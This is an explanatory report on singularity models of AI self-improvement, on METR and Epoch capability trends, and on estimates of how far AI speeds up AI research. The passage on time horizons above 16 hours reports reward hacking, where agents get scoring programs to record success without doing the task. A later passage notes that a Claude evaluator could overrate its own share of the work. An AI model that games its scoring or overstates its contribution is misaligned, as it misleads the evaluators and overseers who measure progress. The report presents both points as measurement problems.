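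In the research equation, this model has an ε of 1, because ideas never get harder to find and doubling the labour always doubles progress. Ord objects that chip progress has needed ever more labour and capital. Here too, the length of the countdown is much more precise than its start date. A transcriber's list of Solomonoff's estimates puts the arrival of self-improving AI anywhere from 1991 to 2045.

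### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the research equation, growth that is faster than exponential always ends in a singularity. Ord shows that this results from the equation's form, in which the speed of progress is a power of *A*. If the speed were instead proportional to *A* × log *A*, growth would be faster than exponential but would never reach a singularity. This could happen if *A* is the number of AI researchers and each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of that number, because researchers benefit slightly from having more colleagues to learn from.

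The growth rate is now proportional to log *A*. It still rises without limit, but each doubling of *A* adds a fixed amount to it, whereas in the research equation each doubling multiplies it. The second doubling takes roughly half as long as the first, the third a third as long, and the fourth a quarter as long. These times add up like the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which has no finite sum, so *A* never reaches infinity.

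The table compares this pattern with one in which each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months in both cases.

| Doublings completed | Months, if each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the last | Months, if the *n*th doubling takes 1/*n* as long as the first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 14.1 | 10.3 |
| 10 | 17.7 | 13.2 |
| 40 | 19.0 | 19.3 |
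| 1,000 | 19.0 | 33.7 |
| Infinitely many | 19.0 | never |

The curve that never becomes infinite is ahead for the first 37 doublings, by which time *A* has grown more than a hundred billionfold. Real AI progress would probably hit some limit long before the other curve took the lead. Knowing whether a model contains a singularity is therefore little help in judging how fast *A* grows over the range that anyone is likely to experience.

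Ord concedes that only a narrow range of speeds avoids the singularity this way. Speeds proportional to A × log A, or to a few slightly faster functions, don't reach infinity in finite time, but a speed proportional to A^1.001 does. If ideas also got harder to find, growth could easily drop out of this range. He says the result would be little more than an interesting footnote if it were his only one.

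### Generation time

Ord's more important correction is that self-improvement happens in rounds. In the research equation, every improvement instantly speeds up the search for the next one. In reality, developers, human or otherwise, have to design a system, train it and put it to work before it can contribute to its successor. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time.

If every round takes three months, only four rounds fit into a year. Each raises capability by a finite amount, so capability is still finite after any number of years, however large the improvements are. A loop therefore can't produce a singularity if its generation time is constant, or if its generation time keeps falling but never drops below some minimum above zero.

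A singularity requires infinitely many rounds of self-improvement before some date. Ord proves that this produces a singularity if and only if two conditions hold. First, the rounds must get shorter fast enough that their total time is finite, which he calls the Zeno condition. Second, the gains must add up to infinity, though each gain can be smaller than the one before.

Meeting one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for failing the other. In one of Ord's examples, the *n*th round takes 1/n units of time and multiplies capability by 2^A, an absurdly large gain. There is still no singularity, because the total time grows without limit. A singularity does occur in another example, where the *n*th round takes 1/n^1.01 units and adds only 1/n to capability. The roboticist Hans Moravec had found a similar threshold in his own versions of Solomonoff's model.

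Shrinking doubling times, the usual sign of an approaching singularity, can therefore be misleading. Imagine a loop in which each round takes three months. The first round doubles *A* once, the second doubles it twice, the third four times and the fourth eight times. The average doubling time falls from three months to 1.5 months, then to 0.75 and 0.375. Someone who measured the doubling time once per round might apply the arithmetic of Solomonoff's model to this halving and predict that *A* would become infinite six months after the start. But each round still takes three months, however many doublings it contains, so only two rounds fit into six months, and *A* rises eightfold. After a year it has risen about 33,000-fold, which is extraordinary but finite.

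AI could shorten the rounds by making training more efficient, and Solomonoff's model depends on its rounds getting shorter in this way. But Ord thinks it highly unlikely that the time per round can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops take only seconds, such as when an AI system rewrites the software that manages its tools and instructions, but these improve only a small part of the system and would probably run out of gains if the rest stayed the same. Training a large model takes months, and developing a new chip-making technology can take decades.

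If generation time has a minimum, Ord thinks growth could plausibly pass through four stages. It begins at the exponential pace of human research, then becomes superexponential while AI shortens each generation. Once generations can't get any shorter, and each still improves the system by the same percentage, growth becomes exponential again at a much faster rate. Finally, it levels off as the possible improvements run out. A formula with a singularity might fit the superexponential stage well and still give a date for a singularity that never happens.

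### What a fixed delay does

Li and colleagues reach a similar result by adding a fixed deployment delay, *D*, to the research equation. Research labour then depends on how good AI was *D* months ago, while the difficulty of finding new ideas depends on how good it is now. They prove that *A* stays finite at all times, however large r is and however short the delay.

This is because labour over the next *D* months depends only on progress that has already happened. A finite workforce makes finite progress in that period, so the workforce for the next period is also finite, and so on. The original equation has no such period because new labour arrives at the same instant as the improvement that made it possible. Li and colleagues also prove that a version in which ideas arrive at random times never reaches infinity if deployment takes a fixed time.

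Growth is still extremely fast if r is above 1. In the long run, the logarithm of *A* is multiplied by r every *D* months. With a three-month delay and r = 1.386, the logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months. Once that pattern had set in, an *A* of one thousand would become a million in about six months, a trillion in about a year, and a trillion trillion in a little over a year and a half.

Any delay rules out a singularity, but its length still matters a great deal. With a one-day delay, the logarithm of *A* would double about every two days. This growth is mathematically different from a singularity, but the difference wouldn't help anyone living through it. The theorem refutes a literal prediction of infinity but leaves open how alarming the finite growth would be.

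The outcome also depends on where the delay is. Li and colleagues note that their proof does not cover systems with an additional channel of instantaneous feedback. A system in which some improvements helped research immediately while others had to wait for a new training run would need separate analysis. Ord's condition still suggests checking whether the immediate improvements could sustain unlimited progress by themselves.

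### Reading the infinity

Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects any real quantity to become infinite. Modellers take the infinity as a sign that the model stops working before then, much as physicists assume that some unknown process must take over where their equations produce a singularity. Chan and colleagues add that r must eventually fall below 1 because AI progress will reach computational and physical limits, though nobody knows how far away those limits are.

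A model can be useful up to the point where it fails. Exponential growth describes bacteria in a dish well until they start to run out of food, even though it implies an infinite mass of bacteria if continued forever. Similarly, when r is above 1, the research equation could still predict the time to reach a finite level. In the 16.65-month example, *A* reaches ten times its starting level after 9.9 months and a thousand times after 15.5 months. If the model broke down at that point, both times would be unaffected, but the date when *A* becomes infinite would be meaningless.

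If it broke down at twofold, however, the model would be of little use after the first four months. The equation does not show where the breakdown would occur.

For some measures, though, infinity would not signal a breakdown. One example is the average time an AI system works before it makes a mistake, which becomes infinite if its success rate on a particular set of tasks rises to 100 per cent. Ord thinks METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like this. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in METR's tests, but the system could still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples. An infinite time horizon would not necessarily shorten the generation time either, because a system that can handle longer tasks does not necessarily work faster.

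## How fast AI capabilities are rising

Most forecasts that extend the pace of AI progress use one of two series. One is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. The other is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. Both have risen faster since 2024. But METR's tasks are now too easy to measure the best models, and ECI points have no fixed meaning outside the index.

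### How METR measures a time horizon

Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that AI models learn to ace each benchmark soon after its release. Scores on the harder benchmark that replaces it aren't comparable with the old ones. METR's solution, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), was to rate every task by how long it takes a person, which puts a one-second question and a 16-hour project on the same scale.

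METR pays skilled professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable times, it falls back on estimates. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, which makes about a thousand runs in all, and METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the results:

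probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × log₂(h/t)))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the time horizon, and *s* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithm is zero, so the probability of success is one half. METR also publishes an 80 per cent time horizon. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that it comes from the same curve.

A time horizon of two hours refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. When GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, attempted tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

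The curve of success rate against task length can be very flat. METR estimates the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours for 50 per cent success and about 70 minutes for 80 per cent, which implies an *s* of roughly 0.41. On that curve, the model succeeds on 60 per cent of six-hour tasks and 40 per cent of 24-hour tasks. If its success rate on long tasks rose by ten percentage points, its 50 per cent time horizon would roughly double. Small errors in scoring long tasks therefore cause large errors in the time horizon.

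METR describes the 50 and 80 per cent trends as very similar, but some commenters on the blog post *METR Time Horizons* disagree. In early 2026, they noticed that the 80 per cent figures seemed to have returned to their older, slower growth after OpenAI's o3 model, while the 50 per cent figures kept climbing fast. One possible reason is noise in the recent 50 per cent estimates.

### The series and its doubling times

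The table shows how METR's estimates have grown, using the values that METR or others reported at the time. The first three values come from Second Thoughts. The post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* quotes METR's figures for Opus 4.5, and AIgazine's *Claude Opus 4.6 Sets New AI Task Time Horizon Record* reports those for Opus 4.6.

| Model | Released or announced | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
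|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 minutes | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 50 minutes | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 14.5 hours | 6 to 98 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | |

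The series' doubling time depends on the starting year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a doubling time of 196 days since 2019 (about 3.6-fold growth a year), 131 days since 2023 (about 7-fold) and 89 days since 2024 (about 17-fold). The period since 2024 is the most relevant to current progress, but it contains the fewest models, so one or two unusual results can change its doubling time a lot.

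The measured pace also depends on the choice of tasks. For the January update, METR raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 and re-estimated 14 of its 33 models. Most of the new values were within the old confidence intervals, but estimates tended to fall for older models and rise for recent ones. GPT-4's fell from about 5 minutes to 3.5, and GPT-5's rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes. This shortened the average doubling time between the two releases from about six months to just under five, though the models had not changed.

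On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a technique that discourages extreme values when fitting a curve. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the fix lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon fell from 14.5 hours to about 12. At one doubling every four months, that drop equals about one month of progress, so the correction made little difference to the trend. Globaia, a website that charts METR's data, gives a doubling time of 129 days since 2023, using figures from April.

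### Beyond 16 hours

When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds 50 per cent of the time, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. If the model completes most of the longest tasks, that length is beyond the range of the data, and the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

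This problem had been growing for a while. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 was more than 20 hours because METR had too few long tasks to rule such a value out. METR did not think that limit reflected the model's actual capabilities.

Cheating makes the estimates even less certain. An agent can sometimes get a scoring program to record a success without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches for suspicious runs with software and by hand, and human reviewers decide how to score them. In METR's June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's time horizon was about 11 hours if runs with cheating counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered neither figure robust. The difference is a factor of about 25, or around a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months.

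METR could add longer tasks, but calibrating them takes a lot of human work. One attempt at a 200-hour task takes a person five weeks at 40 hours a week, and METR needs several people to attempt each task. Other test suites have similar problems. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tests how well models do without written reasoning. OpenAI's Astra scores so close to the top of the paper's test suite that its estimated time horizon ranges from 8 minutes to an hour.

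Because of the ceiling, METR's series can't establish whether doubling times shrank during 2026. That matters a great deal for forecasts of a singularity that assume doubling times will keep shrinking. The series is still good evidence that time horizons grew very quickly up to early 2026, at least on tasks like METR's.

### How the Epoch index combines benchmarks

The ECI gets past the ceilings of individual tests by linking tests together. Suppose an older model has taken tests A and B, and a newer one has taken B and C because A is now too easy. Their scores on B show how far apart the two models are, and the newer model's scores on B and C show how much harder C is than B. The first version of the index, described in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, combined nearly 40 benchmarks, and Globaia now counts more than 50.

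Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes a calculation of this kind for an index of mathematics tests. Each model has an ability θ, and each question has a difficulty *b* and a steepness *a*. The probability that the model answers correctly is:

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ−b)))

Software finds the values that best fit all the scores at once. The index uses the same S-shaped curve as METR, except that a question's difficulty depends on which models get it wrong instead of how long it takes a person. It therefore needs no human timings, but its units aren't tied to anything outside the tests. For the ECI, Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other score is relative to those two.

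Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI finds that the best score rose by 6 points a year among older models and has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. These models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI had earlier dated the change to April 2024, with growth of about 8 points a year before and 15 after. That analysis included models from as far back as December 2021, whose scores are very uncertain.

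Growth has been roughly steady since the change. The best score rose from 142.7 in December 2024 to 155.1 in December 2025, a rate of about 12.6 points a year, and then to 162.5 in June 2026, a rate of about 15. This might be a slight acceleration, but the 90 per cent interval for the June model, Claude Fable 5, is more than six points wide, which is over five months of progress. Epoch AI's page *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives that model a score of 167 in September. This was close to the 165.3 that a straight-line trend predicted for its release date, and within the predicted range of 162 to 170.8 for the next record model.

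In November 2026, Globaia put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, against a trend value of about 168 and an upper limit of about 174. But that score isn't on quite the same scale as the trend line, because Epoch recalculates every score when it adds models and benchmarks. Globaia's version has GPT-4 at 122, while the September data had it at 126. One model also can't show whether growth has sped up. The public series hasn't yet shown anything as clear as the doubled pace that METR found among Anthropic's released and unreleased models.

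### Which curve depends on which scale

A gain of 14 points a year is hard to translate into anything people care about, because its value depends on how they use the model. In the formula above, equal gains in ability multiply the odds of a correct answer by equal factors. Suppose the index rises by the same amount each year and each rise doubles those odds. A model that starts with a 50 per cent chance of answering a question correctly will have a 67 per cent chance after one year, 80 per cent after two and 89 per cent after three. Someone who can easily check the answers and discard the bad ones might benefit most from the first year, while the model would still not be accurate enough after the third for someone who needs 99 per cent accuracy.

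It doesn't measure intelligence on a natural scale either. The zero point is arbitrary, so we can't use a 20-point gap between two models to work out how many times more intelligent one is than the other.

The same progress may look linear on the index and exponential in METR's time horizon. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the index rose by about 24 points while METR's revised time horizon doubled about six times, or about four points per doubling. If that ratio held, a steady rise of 14 points a year on the index would correspond to the time horizon doubling about every three and a half months.

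The next table shows a hypothetical AI system whose time horizon doubles three times a year. The last column uses the flat success curve implied by Claude Opus 4.6's figures.

| Year | Time horizon in minutes | Doublings since the start | Success rate on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 8% |
| 1 | 8 | 3 | 23% |
| 2 | 64 | 6 | 51% |
| 3 | 512 | 9 | 78% |
| 4 | 4,096 | 12 | 92% |

Progress accelerates sharply when measured in minutes, is steady when counted in doublings, and speeds up and then slows down when measured by success rate. All three columns are correct, so a forecaster could pick whichever one supports the prediction they prefer.

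Claims about the shape of AI progress are easy to misread because some analyses fit curves to hours and others to the logarithm of hours. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* uses the logarithm of METR's time horizon, so a straight line there means exponential growth in hours, and an exponential curve means growth far faster than exponential. METR uses hours, and found that an exponential fitted the time horizons of its models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. The hyperbola would have implied a finite-time singularity.

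A sudden change of pace is less sensitive to the choice of scale than the shape of the long-run curve is. If the pace abruptly doubles on one scale, it also doubles on any smooth rescaling, because the rescaling stretches the curve by the same amount just before and just after the change. The evidence that something changed in 2024 is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular long-run curve. Epoch AI finds a 90 per cent speed-up in the ECI in April 2024 and a 40 per cent speed-up in METR's series in October 2024. Both show acceleration, but they are not fully independent, since both rely heavily on the sorts of tests that developers were training their models to pass.

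### Narrow gains and broad ones

Cunningham and colleagues give separate conditions for acceleration in narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, and in broad capabilities, which the rest of the economy needs. As before, narrow capabilities accelerate if the total strength of the feedback loops is above 1. The condition for broad capabilities adds a term for how the benefit of better algorithms to work outside AI research changes as the algorithms improve.

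In the earlier example of a loop that accelerates, the total strength was 1.39. If each 1 per cent rise in algorithmic efficiency reduces its percentage benefit to broad capabilities by 0.5 per cent, the extra term is −0.5 and the total falls to 0.89. Algorithms would still improve at an accelerating rate, but progress in broad capabilities would not accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues find this plausible because computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation tasks, while a lack of data may hold back other abilities. They also say that their division is too clean, since a "narrow" acceleration would probably include much of mathematics and coding and could eventually spill over into work that is harder to check.

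Epoch's evidence is consistent with this. Progress has sped up on three of the four measures it studied, all of which concentrate on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check automatically. The fourth, an index based on the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on training for such conditions. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration.

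METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. METR scored its longer tasks for "messiness" on a scale of 0 to 16. Second Thoughts points out that the average was 3.2 and that none scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. METR found that agents did worse on the messier tasks, and that their results fell substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic score. The people whose times METR used as the human baseline were also new to each task, so an eight-hour time horizon is closer to a day's work by a new freelancer than by someone who knows the project.

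These findings show that AI is worse at messy work, but its performance there could still be rising just as fast. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other kinds of task, including self-driving and computer use, often with less robust data, and found similar exponential trends but very different time horizons. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If two fields improve at the same rate, even a large gap in ability can mean a fairly short delay. A field whose time horizon is 100 times shorter than another's is almost four years behind if both double every seven months, and a little over two years behind if they double every four months.

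Some gaps between people and AI have already narrowed. In May 2025, Second Thoughts cited the visual puzzles in the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark as an example of tasks that people could often do in minutes and AI could hardly do at all. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra does much better than earlier models on those puzzles, even without written reasoning.

How companies use AI is a more direct guide to its economic effects. Todd uses revenue as a measure because customers pay for work that is useful to them, and he thinks competition from free models probably keeps prices below the value of that work. By that measure, broad capabilities are growing fast, but the use of agents is still limited. Globaia, citing Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, reports that the best models' scores on four tests of practical agent skills rose from between 1 and 20 per cent to between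 66 and 93 per cent in about two years, while deployment of agents stayed below 10 per cent across most business functions. Some of that gap may exist because firms take time to adopt any new tool, and some because the tests don't cover all the work involved.

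## How much AI speeds up AI research

If AI is causing the faster progress, its effect should be measurable at some stage between the code it writes and the capability of the next model. People use at least four measures: the share of code that AI writes, the output of each researcher, the speed of the whole research organisation, and the rate at which capability grows. Arguments about self-improvement often switch between these measures.

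AI's share of the code, researchers' output, the speed of research and the growth in AI capability can each rise without an equal rise in the next. If a researcher used to type 100 lines a day and now has AI write the same 100 lines, the share of code written by AI has gone from 0 to 100 per cent with no increase in output. Researchers who each get twice as much done may still have to wait for the same chips to finish their experiments. Faster research affects only part of the growth in capability, because some of that growth comes from training on more computing power.

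Suppose a hypothetical company gains 10 points a year on an index of capability, 5 from extra computing power and 5 from better methods. To double its gains to 20 points a year without adding chips any faster, it would need 15 points from better methods. Its research would therefore have to go three times as fast, even if the gains from better methods rose in proportion to the speed of research. The think tank IFP finds empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but thinks the effect of that automation on the pace of capability gains is less well understood.

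### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in May 2026 the company could attribute more than 80 per cent of the lines of code merged into production to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have given a figure of 90 per cent or more, which also counts scripts and experimental code. The remaining lines include code that other software generates automatically, so they aren't all human work. The share can't exceed 100 per cent, so it can rise little further, whatever happens to the speed of research.

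In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* added a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human in the loop. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL3, AI collaborates, doing large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

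According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks drawn from work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. It sorted the tasks into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and agents carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the automation levels. If Claude overrates its own part in the work, the index would be too high, though this would distort the August level more than the rise since February.

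In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary called the figure the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But it measures Claude's share of the work, and the same share could have very different effects on speed. Suppose the 26 per cent represents working time. If supervising Claude took as long as doing those tasks by hand, there would be no gain. If those tasks took no time and the others went at the old pace, the work as a whole would go 1.35 times as fast. If the others also took half as long, it would go 2.7 times as fast.

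OpenAI uses a milestone instead. In a September 2026 post on research acceleration, it said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the system and set the priorities. How much labour it saves depends on how much of the company's research can be divided into well-defined tasks. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's next goal is an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend) by March 2028.

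### Why a tenfold gain in coding need not double research speed

Speeding up one part of a process leaves the other parts to limit the whole. In computing, this is Amdahl's law. If a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast, the whole becomes faster by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a project takes a researcher 40 hours, 20 on coding and 20 on reading, planning and interpreting results. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the coding takes 2 hours and the whole project takes 22, so the researcher is 1.8 times as fast. If the coding became a hundred times as fast, the project would still take 20.2 hours. Faster coding alone could not double the researcher's speed, because the other 20 hours remain.

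The organisation may gain even less. If the researcher also has to wait 40 hours for experiments to run, and can do nothing useful in the meantime, a project that used to take 80 hours now takes 62. The tenfold speedup in coding makes the researcher 1.8 times as fast but the project only 1.3 times as fast.

Anthropic says its engineers produce so much code that human review has become a bottleneck, and that its staff come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

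Anthropic's tests also show uneven gains. In one, Claude has to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic cautions that the gain depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so the test doesn't predict the same gain in real training.

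Anthropic also tested models' judgement. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone in an unproductive direction, and asked various models what they would have done next. A separate Claude, which could see how each session turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time. Among 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. Claude can apparently improve on some of researchers' bad decisions, but these results give little reason to let it take over decisions that researchers already make well.

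Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but they may write more code when coding gets faster. For example, they might run an extra experiment instead of spending a day deciding which experiment to run. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how easily one kind of work can replace another. The table takes a formula that Kwa uses and applies it to the researcher who spent half their time coding before coding became ten times as fast.

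| σ | How well extra code replaces other work | Researcher's output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not at all, as in Amdahl's law | 1.8 times |
| 0.5 | Poorly | 2.3 times |
| 1 | Moderately | 3.2 times |
| 2 | Well | 5.5 times |

So the same tenfold gain might fall short of doubling a researcher's output or multiply it more than fivefold.

### From merged code to a researcher's output

Kwa avoids much of this uncertainty by starting from how much code Anthropic's staff merged instead of how fast they wrote it. He uses this to estimate the "serial researcher uplift", where an uplift of 2 means that AI helps as much as doubling every researcher's speed at everything. If σ is 1 and researchers spent half their time coding before AI, an eightfold rise in merged code gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

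Other values of σ change that answer only slightly. If code is a poor substitute for other work (σ = 0.5), researchers respond to faster coding by spending less of their time on it. To produce eight times as much code, they would have to code about 23 times as fast, and they would spend 17 per cent of their time coding, for an uplift of 2.75. If code is a good substitute (σ = 2), they would have to code only 4.8 times as fast and would spend 83 per cent of their time coding, for an uplift of 2.91. The uplifts are similar partly by coincidence, because σ has almost no effect when code output rises about 7.4-fold, which is close to eightfold.

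The eightfold figure also counts against the strictest version of Amdahl's law. If extra code were useless without more of everything else, sensible researchers would at most double their code output and spend the saved time on other work. But a commenter on Kwa's post pointed out that this assumes researchers don't waste effort on code. Another reader described testing more product ideas, more cheaply, and finding good ones about as often as before.

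A serious problem for the estimate is that AI does some work nobody would otherwise have done. Kwa says that METR's staff now produce a lot of code they would not have written by hand, such as a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks. Anthropic gives a larger example from April 2026, when Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. But Anthropic says nobody would have done the work without Claude, so it did not save the company four years.

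AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code when they could use AI. If the factor at Anthropic is 1.83, near the middle of that range, Kwa's eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4-fold. In a model where AI speeds up routine code more than important code, the uplift then falls to between 1.84 and 2.08.

Kwa still settles on an uplift of about 2.5, and thinks it could be higher because his estimate assumes that AI helps only with code. His colleague Nate Rush puts more weight on the objections. If code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, Rush estimates that the real increase in code is closer to 2.5-fold. Under Kwa's simplest formula, that gives an uplift of about 1.6.

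### Timing developers and asking them

A randomised trial measures productivity without any of these models. In early 2025, METR ran one with experienced open-source developers working on their own projects, randomly choosing which tasks they could use AI for (METR, 2025). The tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, although the developers believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

The slowdown, which sceptics still cite, was measured with early-2025 tools on code the developers already knew very well. By 2026, according to Kwa, developers were so keen to use AI that METR could not run such a trial. The developers who benefit most from AI are probably the least willing to work without it, so a new trial of the rest would understate the effect. The gap between developers' estimates of their speed and their measured speed is harder to dismiss than the slowdown, because most later evidence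 consists of people's estimates of their own productivity.

In May 2026, METR (2026) reported the results of a follow-up survey. The median respondent estimated that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question, and 3 times as fast. METR had expected speed to exceed value, since people do more minor tasks when those tasks become quick. Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around the time of the trial that found a slowdown. The survey and the trial covered different people doing different work, but the comparison still gives some reason to doubt the survey estimates.

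Anthropic's staff gave higher figures. In March 2026, the company polled 130 people in its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. *My picture of the present in AI*, an outside estimate made before that model was announced, put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. In May 2026, METR (2026) criticised a different staff survey, in Anthropic's February risk report, for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

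### From researchers to the organisation

To convert a researcher's gain into a gain for the whole organisation, Kwa borrows a rough formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

research speed = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (growth in computing power)^0.45

With computing power fixed, an uplift of 2.83 makes the organisation 1.77 times as fast. Doubling its speed requires an uplift of about 3.5. This could reconcile Kwa's estimate with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI was "well short of" doubling its overall pace.

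The exponents are guesses, and other estimates differ widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that doubling the overall pace takes an uplift of about 5x, and interprets a model from the forecasting group AI Futures Project as requiring about 8x. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed, which would be about 40x if that was the fourfold gain in its poll. Redwood Research finds that very hard to believe. The table fits a formula of the same kind to each of these thresholds.

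| Who made the estimate | Uplift needed to double the overall pace | Overall pace at an uplift of 2.83 |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, as used by Kwa | 3.5 | 1.8 times |
| Redwood Research | 5 | 1.6 times |
| AI Futures Project | 8 | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic | 40 | 1.2 times |

People who agree on how much AI helps a researcher could therefore still disagree about whether the company had sped up by 20% or 80%.

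Growth in computing power complicates comparisons of research speed over time. Kwa estimates that computing power triples each year, which in Greenblatt's formula multiplies research speed by about 1.6 a year without any help from AI. An organisation can therefore be much faster than it was a year ago, with AI responsible for only part of the difference.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR tried to avoid the conversions by measuring the growth in capability directly, then looking for its cause. It worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November. According to the extracts in Mowshowitz, METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal surveys, headcounts, code statistics, and data on algorithmic efficiency, training compute and spending on AI agents. It also interviewed key staff, holding about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld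 a small amount of relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

The central measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate is that the pace on well-specified tasks was twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. Its wider range, 1.3 to 3, also reflects doubts that a statistical interval can't capture.

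Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher than the 1.7-times acceleration Anthropic had given in its documentation for Haiku 5.5, because METR's includes newer models, some of them unreleased. Three of the newer models finished training between July and October.

METR rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. Compute may well have produced a large part of the progress in both periods, but it can't explain why progress sped up if it grew at the same rate throughout. METR had thought that a marked acceleration would be surprising, because compute matters so much and research has diminishing returns. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

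METR estimates that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, if the company's pace doubled, it would have risen to only 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR thinks that AI's share has grown over time and that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Researchers told METR that the gains come mainly from AI assisting them. According to Globaia's summary, AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, though researchers describe "signs of life".

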